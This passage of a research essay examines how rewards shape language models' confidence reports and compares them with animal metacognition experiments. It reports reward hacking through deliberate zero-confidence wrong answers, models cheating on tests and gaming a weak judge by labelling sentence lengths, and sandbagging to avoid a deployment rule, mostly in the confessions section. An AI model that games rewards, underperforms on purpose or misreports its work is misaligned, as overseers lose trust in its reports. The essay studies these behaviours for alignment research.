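These are large differences, but each figure comes from a single run. Collapse came later or didn't occur in these runs, but they lasted only a few hundred updates, so they can't rule out collapse with longer training. The reward also included a small bonus for putting the answer in the required format, so it wasn't purely internal.

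The choice of questions also affected the collapse. Without KL-Cov, the model that had lost nearly all its accuracy on open-ended mathematics kept 64 per cent of its peak accuracy on questions with ten possible answers. Exploits such as answering 0 to every question are less useful when 0 isn't one of the options.

### Using certainty selectively

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept self-certainty as the only reward but changed how they counted it. They first examined which tokens in an answer produce a useful signal. Rewarding only the most certain tenth of tokens gave fast gains and then a steep decline. Rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement, perhaps because a model can't raise that score by padding an answer with easy text.

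Their method, SIF, ranks each answer's tokens from most to least certain and takes averages at several points in the ranking. One answer beats another if it has the higher average at enough of these points. An answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other eligible attempts at the same problem. Very short answers are ineligible, which blocks the 100-token template. If all the eligible attempts earn the same reward, the method skips that problem.

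The table gives average accuracy on 12 tests of mathematics and science. The SIF column uses the model from the end of training. The other trained models come from the point in training when each did best on a separate set of problems.

| Model | Before training | Self-certainty (Intuitor) | Majority voting | SIF | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
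| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF beat ordinary self-certainty on all three models and majority voting on two. It also beat training on correct answers on two of the three, a result surprising enough that other groups should try to reproduce it. The method doesn't detect answers that are confidently wrong from start to finish, and it still rewards such an answer if it beats the others throughout the ranking.

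Other methods use certainty alongside an external check. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Know When to Explore*, rewarded a model for correct answers and added a small term for certainty. The term favours certainty on problems that the model usually solves and penalises it on problems where it fails more than 40 per cent of the time. The idea is that a confident model on a hard problem will keep making the same mistake. With Qwen2.5-7B, this improved accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 2.9 percentage points on a difficult 2024 mathematics competition and by 1.3 points on the 2025 one. (The published formula for certainty gives higher scores to less likely answers, the reverse of what the explanation requires, so it probably contains a sign error.)

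HyTuning, the method Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Less Data Approximates More*, measures a model's confidence in its final answer after each step of reasoning and averages the increases on a log scale. If confidence rises from 10 to 90 per cent over four steps without falling, the score is ln(9)/4, or about 0.55. If it is 90 per cent from the beginning, the score is 0, because the reasoning added no confidence. Training relies more on a verified worked solution when the score is low, and gives self-certainty more weight when it is high. Ma and colleagues treat only low scores as informative, since reasoning can also raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer.

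In tests of HyTuning, internal reward was most useful when verified solutions were scarce. With few available, HyTuning raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on tests of cybersecurity and general knowledge from 39.8 to 54.1 per cent, while Intuitor reached 49.4 per cent and GRPO 49.2 per cent. With full supervision, GRPO reached 57.0 per cent and HyTuning 56.7 per cent.

### When to use an internal reward, and when to stop

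An internal reward works best on a model that is usually right when it is confident but doesn't yet answer consistently. In most of these experiments, the benefit came within the first few dozen updates, though the number depends on how many problems each update includes and how large a step it takes. He et al. varied four training settings across five internal rewards and found that performance eventually declined under nearly every combination. Even the most stable settings they found led to collapse after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through some 17,000 problems.

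Training on a small set of problems is safer, and He and colleagues recommend internal rewards for *test-time training*, in which a model adapts to the particular questions it is given. They reason that a small set changes the model locally and gives it less opportunity to learn one trick for every problem. Training can help even if the model's confidence is misplaced on the training problems. They trained a model separately on six problems for which the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and it still went from wrong to right on two problems it had never seen, presumably because its confidence was better founded there. Jin and colleagues also found that collapse was slower in test-time training. For ordinary training on code, they advise obtaining real tests if possible and otherwise using internal rewards only in the early stages.

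Stopping early requires knowing when accuracy has peaked, and the internal reward can't show this. Lu and colleagues recorded self-certainty rising in two models while the models' accuracy on separate mathematics problems fell to zero. Intuitor's results look respectable in their table because the team used problems with known answers to choose the best point in training. Without those problems, they would have seen only rising self-certainty and had no reason to stop. Even a small answer key used only to decide when to stop is an external check, and it acts on the model through outer selection.

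## How external reward shapes reports of confidence

Scoring a system against an answer key puts pressure on what it says about itself as well as on its answers. If a language model can express doubt, and its score depends on whether it does, training will favour whichever statement scores higher. Training can't teach a thermostat to overstate its confidence, because a thermostat makes no statements about its own reliability.

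### Why guessing pays

Most tests give a language model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than declining, however small p is. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, and about 70 if it guesses.

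A penalty for errors can change this. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p exceeds t. With t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point and the bluffing model's score falls to about 40. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed adding such penalties for wrong answers to the main tests and stating the confidence threshold t in each question. A model that estimates its confidence accurately can then use the same rule at every threshold, answering only when its confidence exceeds t. Without a stated threshold, developers have to choose between more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

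Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors begin in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but developers compete on tests that give no credit for that answer. The model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

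Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth might still score such an admission below a fair answer with invented details. They also reproduced OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This evidence establishes that the incentive exists and that one model changed in the expected direction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the grading, which would require training the same model under different marking rules. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

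Other researchers mostly accept that the incentive exists but doubt that it is the whole explanation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that models have no mechanism for distinguishing their own ignorance from ambiguity in a question. Better marking wouldn't fix either problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, itself treats accuracy-only scoreboards as one cause among several.

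In a blog post also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, Abbott objects that OpenAI confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. This seems a fairer criticism of the summary than of the paper, which separates plausible strings from valid ones and derives the error rate from the difficulty of telling them apart. But Kalai and colleagues concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories, because a biography can contain one false date or twenty, and a speaker can hedge or leave out a doubtful detail.

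### Teaching a model to decline

Giving partial credit for declining has the same effect as penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns c and a wrong answer earns 0, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds c. Arora, Liu and colleagues found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) that training often fails to produce this behaviour.

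In one experiment, a small network in a maze could look for the goal or walk to a safe square that was much easier to reach. With a reward of 0.4 for the safe square, two standard algorithms, one of them GRPO, soon trained the network to always go there. With the other algorithm, a reward of 0.1 made the network stop using the safe square, 0.2 left it with a mediocre success rate, and every value tested from 0.3 upwards made it always choose the safe square.

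At first the network solved few mazes, so the safe square was the better choice. But once it almost always chose that square, it rarely attempted the maze and had little chance to improve. Arora and colleagues proved that the learning signal shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the other outcomes.

Their remedy is to maximise a different quantity,

(1 − c) ln P(success) + c ln(1 − P(error)).

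The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the pressure to keep trying never disappears. The best policy also changes. Suppose c is 0.8 and each attempt at a problem has a 50 per cent chance of success. Expected reward is highest if the model always declines, whereas the new quantity is highest if it tries 40 per cent of the time.

Arora and colleagues then trained language models on mathematics with five levels of caution, signalling each level with a sentence added to the problem. On a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting answered 8.9 per cent of problems wrongly, compared with 79.1 per cent for a model trained only on correctness. Its success rate was only 3.1 points lower. The cautious model must have declined roughly three-quarters of the problems, nearly all of which it would otherwise have got wrong.

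### Paying for honest probabilities

Declining is a yes-or-no decision, but a model can also state a probability. The *Brier score*, a standard measure from weather forecasting, penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

−[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

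The first term is zero when q equals p, so reporting confidence honestly maximises the expected reward for any given answer. That reward is then −p(1 − p), which creates a problem when the model can also choose its answer. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, reported honestly, earns −0.24 on average. An answer that is certain to be right earns 0 when given with full confidence, but so does one that the model knows to be wrong and gives with 0 per cent confidence. The model can therefore earn the maximum reward by giving an obviously wrong answer to every question and reporting no confidence in it.

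Adding 1 point for a right answer removes the problem, because the honest reporter now expects

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward rises with p, the probability that the answer is correct, so the model gets the most reward by giving its best answer and stating its true confidence. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being correct, reported honestly, receives 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence still receives 0.

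The combined reward equals a weighted total of scores from hypothetical quizzes that use the penalty t/(1 − t), with one quiz for every threshold t from 0 to 1. The model states its confidence q once, and an examiner answers on its behalf in every quiz where t is below q and declines in the rest. If each quiz has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, as in the combined reward. Overstating q makes the examiner answer in quizzes where declining would have been better.

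Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They used questions that require combining two paragraphs, and removed one or both from two-thirds of the examples so that the model often lacked the evidence. The table compares several sources of confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. The last column gives the probability that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

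| Source of the confidence figure | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Trained on correctness, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Same model, probability of its answer's tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Same model, simple probe of its activations | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Same model, judged by a separate trained model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
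| Trained on the combined reward, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error and a Brier score of 0.37 each, and its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that always claimed 100 per cent confidence and was right 63 per cent of the time would produce the same figures.

The combined reward reduced the calibration error to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy, but a model that stated the average success rate of 62 per cent for every answer would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.24. Damani and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.21, down from 0.37, so most of the improvement could have come from learning the average success rate. The ranking figure of 0.69 shows that the model also learned something about individual answers.

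These effects partly carried over to six other sets of questions, where calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.21 after training with the combined reward and 0.46 after training on correctness alone. Damani and colleagues also trained separate models on 15,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, calibration error was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with correctness alone.

### Rewards that invite deliberate mistakes

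The bonus for correctness has to be large enough relative to the Brier penalty, or a model can earn more by making a deliberate mistake and reporting zero confidence, which earns 0. If the designer multiplies the penalty by k, a model that has probability p of being right and reports it honestly has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p). With k = 2, this is negative for any p between 0 and one half. For a model with a 40 per cent chance of being right, it is −0.08.

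Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this *confidence reward hacking*. They worked out which pairs of rewards, f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, prevent it. Honest reporting must maximise expected reward, and the expected reward for honest reporting must never fall as p rises. As reported confidence rises, f must not fall and g must not rise. Every scheme that satisfies these conditions is equivalent to a weighted series of threshold quizzes plus a fixed reward for each outcome, with the reward for right answers at least as large as the reward for wrong ones.

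A logarithmic penalty is harder to make safe against deliberate mistakes. A system that reports confidence q receives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a confident error has no limit. Suppose a correct answer also earns 1 point, and the system's best answer has probability p of being right. If p is below about 0.65, the system expects a higher score from giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence.

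Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards. The table shows accuracy on questions with paragraphs removed, grouped by difficulty, and on the easiest group in a set of difficult mathematics problems.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
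| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic, at about a fifth of the weight | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

With the double Brier penalty, accuracy fell by about 16 per cent of its original level on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as would be expected if the model had learned to give up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Near the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic penalty did more damage, perhaps because it rewards deliberate mistakes more. A deliberate mistake gains up to 0.125 points over an honest attempt with the double Brier penalty, and up to about 0.31 with the logarithmic one.

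The theory didn't predict every result. On another set of mathematics problems, the double Brier penalty hardly changed accuracy, even in the hardest group, where the model was right less than a third of the time. Conversely, one scheme that passes all of Tan and colleagues' conditions reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems in the table from 53.1 to 33.1 per cent. That scheme gives an honest report of 50 per cent confidence a reward of only about 0.15, compared with 0.25 from correctness and Brier, so its incentive to improve a weak answer may have been too small to guide training.

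Rewards can also bias reports of confidence without favouring dishonesty. Tan and colleagues compared schemes that all favour reporting the true probability but differ in how heavily they penalise figures slightly above or below it. Models trained with lighter penalties for overconfidence were generally more overconfident. Training never reaches the best policy exactly, so the penalties for small errors affect which errors remain.

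### When the reward ignores admissions

Many training rewards don't depend on what the model reports about its own performance. If a program checks only whether an answer is right, the reward is the same whether or not the model admits that it failed. On a simple reading of the causal diagram, the model therefore has no incentive to make or withhold that admission.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to report failures, then trained it 20 times, rewarding only solved puzzles. Across the 20 runs, the model solved between 34 and 49 per cent of puzzles and admitted between 26 and 90 per cent of its failures.

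The average rate of admission fell only slightly, from 68 to 63 per cent, and half the runs ended above the starting level. The reward let admission rates drift rather than pushing them consistently down, and tiny differences could change their direction. In one test, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, and admission rates ranged from 19 to 85 per cent.

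Training still put some indirect pressure on admissions, because they appear in failed attempts, and training makes everything in a failed attempt less likely when other attempts at the same puzzle succeed. When Feng and colleagues shielded the admission from this effect in three pairs of runs, the admission rate rose by 19 points on average. Later experiments didn't show that shielding reliably made runs more alike.

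The drift also affected the phrase "Thanks for the question", which was taught without any rule for when to use it and ended up in anywhere from none to 90 per cent of responses. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, the model followed the rule perfectly to the end in 19 of 20 runs. Penalising departures from the original model on failed attempts also made admissions more consistent, but the small model solved fewer puzzles.

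### Confessions

A designer can reward a model for dependable admissions, but if a single reward covers both the answer and the admission, a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the two rewards. After answering, the model receives a system message requesting a *confession*, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and then admits it keeps any reward it gained by cheating.

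In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honest confessions should earn more reward even when the judge doesn't know what really happened, because honesty is easier. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the tests. Cheating is then more likely to earn reward for the answer. In its confession, however, the model can point to the line of code where it cheated, which is easy to check. If a denial would fool the judge half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward as long as the judge accepts the admission more than half the time.

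OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. If it did so 20 per cent of the time, for example, it failed to confess 22 per cent of those violations.

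Another experiment used a weak judge for both answers and confessions. One task was to write a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their length, and the judge became worse at noticing violations. But the model's confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted almost every violation. This supports the claim that honesty was the easier option, although a sentence of the wrong length is unusually simple to confess to.

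The method reveals misconduct but doesn't prevent it, and OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept. In most cases where the model failed to confess, it hadn't recognised its mistake. In a later training run, Barak and colleagues found that the model became more likely to state plainly that it had failed, except on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. There it often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. A confession also covers only what the model is asked to report, and monitors often did worse when they used confessions instead of the model's written reasoning.

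Even if confessions and answers are rewarded separately, training on confessions could change the answers, because the same weights produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer.

Some admissions are also false. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four habits that they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 per cent. Researchers who use a reward that makes admissions more frequent need to check just as carefully for false ones.

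### The estimate or the report

All of these rewards act on what a model writes. There is strong evidence that they change its reports, but it is much less clear whether they change an estimate inside the model.

Some results suggest that a model can retain information about whether its answers are right even when its reports of confidence are useless. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the stated confidence of the model trained on correctness didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the probabilities of its answer tokens ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72 per cent of the time. Arora and colleagues give examples of a similar model whose written reasoning contains remarks such as "Not sure" just before it commits to a guess. Feng and colleagues found that inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission made their model's admissions more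 consistent, but telling it that its previous attempt was wrong did not. In that format, at least, part of the difficulty was starting the report.

Other results in Damani and colleagues' table are harder to interpret. The simple probe scored only 0.55, which could mean that the model's activations contained little information about correctness or that the probe was too crude to find it. Stated confidence was almost as uninformative before training, at 0.54, so training on correctness could remove little information from it. The table also has no token probabilities for the untrained model, so we cannot tell whether the figure of 0.72 was a decline.

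GPT-4's loss of calibration doesn't settle the matter either, because a token probability is partly a decision about how often to give an answer. Suppose the evidence favours option A over option B by 60 to 40. A model that chooses in those proportions is right 52 per cent of the time, while one that always chooses A is right 60 per cent of the time. Rewarding correctness therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, even if nothing else in the model changes.

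A better experiment would take the same measurements on the same questions before and after training. If activations still separated right from wrong answers as well as before, but stated confidence no longer did, training would have changed only the report. If both got worse, training would probably have damaged the estimate as well. Researchers could also alter the internal signal directly and see whether the model checks its work or declines to answer more often, as well as stating a different number. These experiments would not settle whether such a signal amounts to introspection.

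Another approach is to freeze the trained model and train a new reporter, such as an adapter, to read its activations. If a little training produced accurate confidence, the information must have been available, but it might have been available from the question and written solution alone. The separate model in Damani and colleagues' table read only those and reached 0.66. A new reporter would have to do clearly better than such a model before its success counted as evidence of an estimate inside the trained model.

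## Whether self-monitoring is more than a trained response

An animal can't state a probability, so psychologists who study animal uncertainty let it decline a question. It might decline only because rewards have taught it to do so when it sees or hears certain things. Self-monitoring would then be another reaction to the world, as we would expect if self-evaluating systems and reactive controllers don't differ in kind. But if the animal declines because it has some estimate of its own accuracy, and its reward history can't explain its choices, the estimate influences behaviour in its own right.

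### The dolphin's third paddle

A team led by the psychologist J. David Smith published the first experiment of this kind in 1995. A bottlenose dolphin called Natua heard a tone on each trial and touched one of two paddles. On half the trials the tone was 2,100 Hz, and the left paddle was correct. On the rest it was anywhere from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz, and the right paddle was correct. Touching a third paddle earned no reward in itself but replaced the trial with an easy one with a tone of 1,200 Hz.

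Natua gained most by using the third paddle only for tones he was likely to misjudge, and he generally did. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) reports that the limit of his hearing in this task was about 2,080 Hz and that he declined most often near 2,085 Hz. On some trials he also swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who didn't know the pitch rated this behaviour, and their ratings rose and fell with pitch much as his refusals did.

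Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* lists four mechanisms that could produce this result. Natua might have felt uncertain. He might have learned that tones in a certain range rarely led to a fish. He might have noticed his own hesitation, which tends to come before mistakes. Or, since all three paddles were available at once, he might have touched the third only because he had no strong tendency to touch either of the others.

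Hampton calls a mechanism private if it depends on information only the animal can access, and public if an observer could use the same information. The pitch of a tone and a waggling head are both public. To test whether the dolphin Natua had learned to avoid particular pitches, Hampton suggests moving the whole task up to a range of 2,200 to 3,100 Hz. A dolphin with a general ability to monitor its uncertainty should immediately decline the difficult tones in the new range, while one that had learned to avoid certain pitches would have to learn again which ones to avoid.

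### A fixed preference that looks like doubt

By the 2000s, researchers usually looked for two signs of *metacognition*, the monitoring of one's own thinking. An animal should decline difficult trials more often than easy ones. It should also be more accurate on trials it chooses to answer than on trials it must answer, and this advantage should grow with difficulty. Crystal and Foote argue in *Metacognition in animals* that a simple model without metacognition shows both signs.

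In the model, a stimulus produces an impression that varies slightly from one trial to the next. The tendency to answer "low" is strongest when the impression is near the low end of the range and weakens towards the middle, and the tendency to answer "high" does the reverse. The tendency to decline is weak but the same everywhere, because declining has sometimes been rewarded. The model gives the response with the strongest tendency, so it declines near the middle, where the tendencies to answer "low" and "high" are both weaker than the tendency to decline.

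Suppose a difficult tone gives an animal a clear impression of the right answer 40 per cent of the time, a clear impression of the wrong one 10 per cent of the time, and an impression near the middle the other 50 per cent. If the animal must answer, it guesses in the middle cases and is right 65 per cent of the time. If it can decline, it skips the middle cases and is right in 80 per cent of the rest. An easy tone gives a clear, correct impression 95 per cent of the time and one near the middle otherwise, so the animal is right 97.5 per cent of the time when it must answer, and in 100 per cent of the cases it answers when it can decline. The option to decline therefore raises accuracy by 2.5 points on the easy tone and 15 points on the difficult one, although the animal has no estimate of its own accuracy.

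Smith's own group published this model in 2008 to explain an experiment in which Crystal and Foote had reported metacognition in rats. Crystal and Foote accepted the criticism of their rat experiment and extended it to the experiments on monkeys.

They also summarise the philosopher Peter Carruthers's distinction between first-order explanations, which involve only beliefs about the world, and metacognition, which requires beliefs about one's own beliefs. In a first-order explanation, Natua might weakly expect a fish from the left paddle and just as weakly expect one from the right, without thinking about what he knows. Rosa likewise points out that a creature can be uncertain without representing anything about itself.

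Smith and colleagues reply that 2,085 Hz is a small fraction of a semitone below 2,100 Hz. They argue that no known ear could treat tones there as a separate class, so Natua couldn't have learned to avoid them. This is a good objection to the idea that he avoided particular pitches, but it doesn't affect the model with a constant tendency to decline, which doesn't depend on such a class.

Their other objection is that these models would also fit a person who plainly knew they didn't know, so a good fit can't show that an animal lacks metacognition. That seems right, but it also means the pattern of refusals can't show that an animal has it.

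A later experiment gives better evidence that self-monitoring is more than a trained response. Two macaques judged whether a box of pixels was sparse or dense, and could decline to answer. When they had to hold something else in memory at the same time, they declined much less often, but their "sparse" and "dense" responses changed little. Declining therefore seems to require working memory in a way that ordinary answers don't. The simple model doesn't predict this unless one adds the assumption that a memory load weakens the tendency to decline.

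### Declining a test before seeing it

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, designed a memory test that excludes several of the alternatives. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from a set of four. On two-thirds of trials, it could first choose whether to take the test, which earned a peanut for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, or decline it for a less attractive food pellet. On the other trials, it had to take the test.

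The choice came before the four pictures appeared, so the monkey had no answer to hesitate over and no competing response to make.

The two monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they couldn't avoid. They declined more often after longer delays. When Hampton left out the picture at the start, leaving nothing to remember, they declined most of the tests. They also got new pictures every day, which rules out a learned dislike of particular images. Hampton tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely explanation. The monkeys could still have been recognising whether they were in an attentive state, perhaps from their posture, though seeing a picture would then have to trigger that state.

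Crystal and Foote think their model still applies if a fading memory replaces an impression of pitch. After a long delay the memory is weak, so the constant tendency to decline is stronger. But since the test pictures weren't yet visible, the strength of the memory must have affected the decision to take a test, not only the choice among answers.

Both sides can therefore agree that the strength of the monkey's memory controlled its decision. They disagree about whether responding to that strength amounts to knowing about it. A self-evaluating system needs only an estimate of its own reliability that affects what it does, and the strength of a memory could serve as that estimate. By this low standard, Hampton's monkeys probably qualify as self-evaluating systems even if Crystal and Foote are right about the mechanism.

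Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, extended the finding to six monkeys, whose use of the decline option carried over to three new conditions. In other experiments, monkeys looked down opaque tubes before choosing one, mainly when they hadn't seen someone hide the food. Monkeys have also bet more tokens on right answers than on wrong ones before learning the result. Hampton notes that slow answers predicted both mistakes and small bets, so the monkeys might have been using their own speed as a cue.

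Pigeons haven't reliably passed such tests. Training with rewards therefore isn't enough by itself to produce the behaviour.

### Holding back the reward

Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006), in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty*, tried to break the link between individual responses and rewards. People and two monkeys performed a pixel-density task in blocks of four trials and received feedback only at the end of each block, in a rearranged order. This made it hard to connect a reward or penalty with a particular stimulus or answer. The people and one of the monkeys still declined trials in a way that didn't depend on their feedback history in the task.

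Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Reinforcement and Metacognition*, found this less convincing. They pointed out that the monkeys declined stimuli they answered correctly 95 per cent of the time as often as stimuli they answered correctly 24 per cent of the time. A constant tendency to decline, competing with two weak tendencies to answer, might produce that pattern.

The figure of 24 per cent is well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Without immediate feedback, the monkeys' dividing line between "sparse" and "dense" may have moved away from the experimenters'. An animal that declined near its own dividing line would be responding to its own uncertainty, but would misjudge how accurate it was. The simple model predicts the same behaviour, so we can't use the figure to choose between the two explanations.

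Jozefowiez and colleagues also argue that no experiment can remove reward altogether. They imagine a quiz with $1,000 for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "don't know". A contestant with no idea of the answer should still guess, as should a language model on a test marked this way. Even a creature with perfect self-knowledge would decline to answer only if doing so brought more reward than guessing. On their view, reward explains why an animal uses the option to decline, and the important question is what information it uses to decide when.

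A behaviour can be both a trained response and self-monitoring, since an animal can learn from reward to act on an estimate of its own reliability. The best evidence for such an estimate is that the behaviour persists when external cues change. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues tested for this by moving people and monkeys between very different tasks, with delayed and rearranged feedback, so that few cues could carry over.

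Opinion has shifted towards the view that at least some monkeys have metacognition. Hampton (2019), who had earlier emphasised alternative explanations, wrote that some monkey metacognition appears to rest on introspection. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review from December 2024, finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can accurately monitor some of their memories. But in these experiments, an animal that declined tests at the right times also earned more or better food. The results therefore support the existence of an internal estimate, but do not show that it can lead an animal to act in ways that earn less reward.

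### Confidence as a teacher

Experiments on people come closer to showing that an internal evaluation can act as a learning signal by itself. In *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* (2016), Guggenmos and colleagues scanned people's brains as they practised a difficult visual task. Participants reported how confident they were but were never told whether they were right.

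The researchers modelled learning as a response to the difference between a person's actual and expected confidence. Activity in mesolimbic brain areas, which also respond to unexpected rewards, followed this difference, and how closely it did so predicted how much each person improved. This correlation doesn't prove that the signal caused the learning, but it is consistent with the idea that confidence can stand in for reward.

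Ptasczynski and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Confidence*, studied choices among options that people had learned to value from feedback. When the feedback stopped, people became more confident and more consistent in their choices. Models in which confidence changed the values fitted this behaviour better than models in which the values stayed fixed or faded. In the best one, the learning signal was the difference between present confidence and a general average of past confidence. In simplified form, the value V of the chosen option changes by

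ΔV = α(c − c̄),

where c is the person's confidence, c̄ is the average and α is a learning rate.

The formula doesn't account for whether the choice was right. Suppose someone's average confidence is 60 per cent, and they wrongly choose option A with 80 per cent confidence. With α = 0.2, this raises A's value by 0.04, making the same mistake more likely next time. A correct choice made with 40 per cent confidence lowers the chosen option's value by 0.04. This kind of learning helps if confident choices are usually right, but it entrenches errors where confidence is misplaced, as training on self-certainty does in language models.

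This rule creates inner selection without external reward, which supports the view that self-evaluation adds a second thing to optimise. The participants presumably still wanted to choose well, and their confidence partly reflected earlier feedback. But in the phases without feedback, no external reward could correct a confident mistake.

### Modules that an agent ignored

Researchers can add self-monitoring to artificial agents, remove it and observe the effect. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (April 2026), Xie did this with small agents in a simulated world. The agents moved around a ring, earning a reward of 1 for eating food and losing 5 if one of two predators caught them.

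Xie gave the agents three modules. A metacognition module produced a confidence score, a measure of surprise and attention weights. A self-model predicted the agent's own internal state five steps ahead. A subjective-time module adjusted how heavily the agent discounted later rewards. At first, the agents received the modules' outputs as extra information they could use or ignore.

The agents ignored the output of their self-monitoring modules. In one run Xie examined closely, confidence stayed near 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.002 over 10,000 steps, and the discount factor varied only between 0.99009 and 0.99027. When Xie changed the confidence figure by 0.5, the agent's choice of actions hardly changed. Xie suggests that the modules mostly repeated information the agent already had from its observations, but later and less accurately.

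Another likely reason is that nothing trained the confidence figure to match the agent's success, so it didn't have to be an estimate of reliability. The metacognition module's own training target was to predict the agent's next internal state, which is how it measured surprise.

Xie then connected the modules directly to the agent's decisions. Low confidence increased exploration, surprise triggered communication between parts of the network, and the self-model's predictions became an input to the part that chose actions. The table shows food eaten per death in a harder version of the world, with noisy observations, some poisonous food and predators that changed speed. Each figure is an average over 20 runs of 50,000 steps.

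| Agent | Food per death |
|---|---|
| No self-monitoring | 1.03 |
| Modules that the agent could ignore | 0.90 |
| Same modules, trained towards random targets | 0.98 |
| Modules connected to decisions | 1.08 |
| Larger network without modules | 1.18 |

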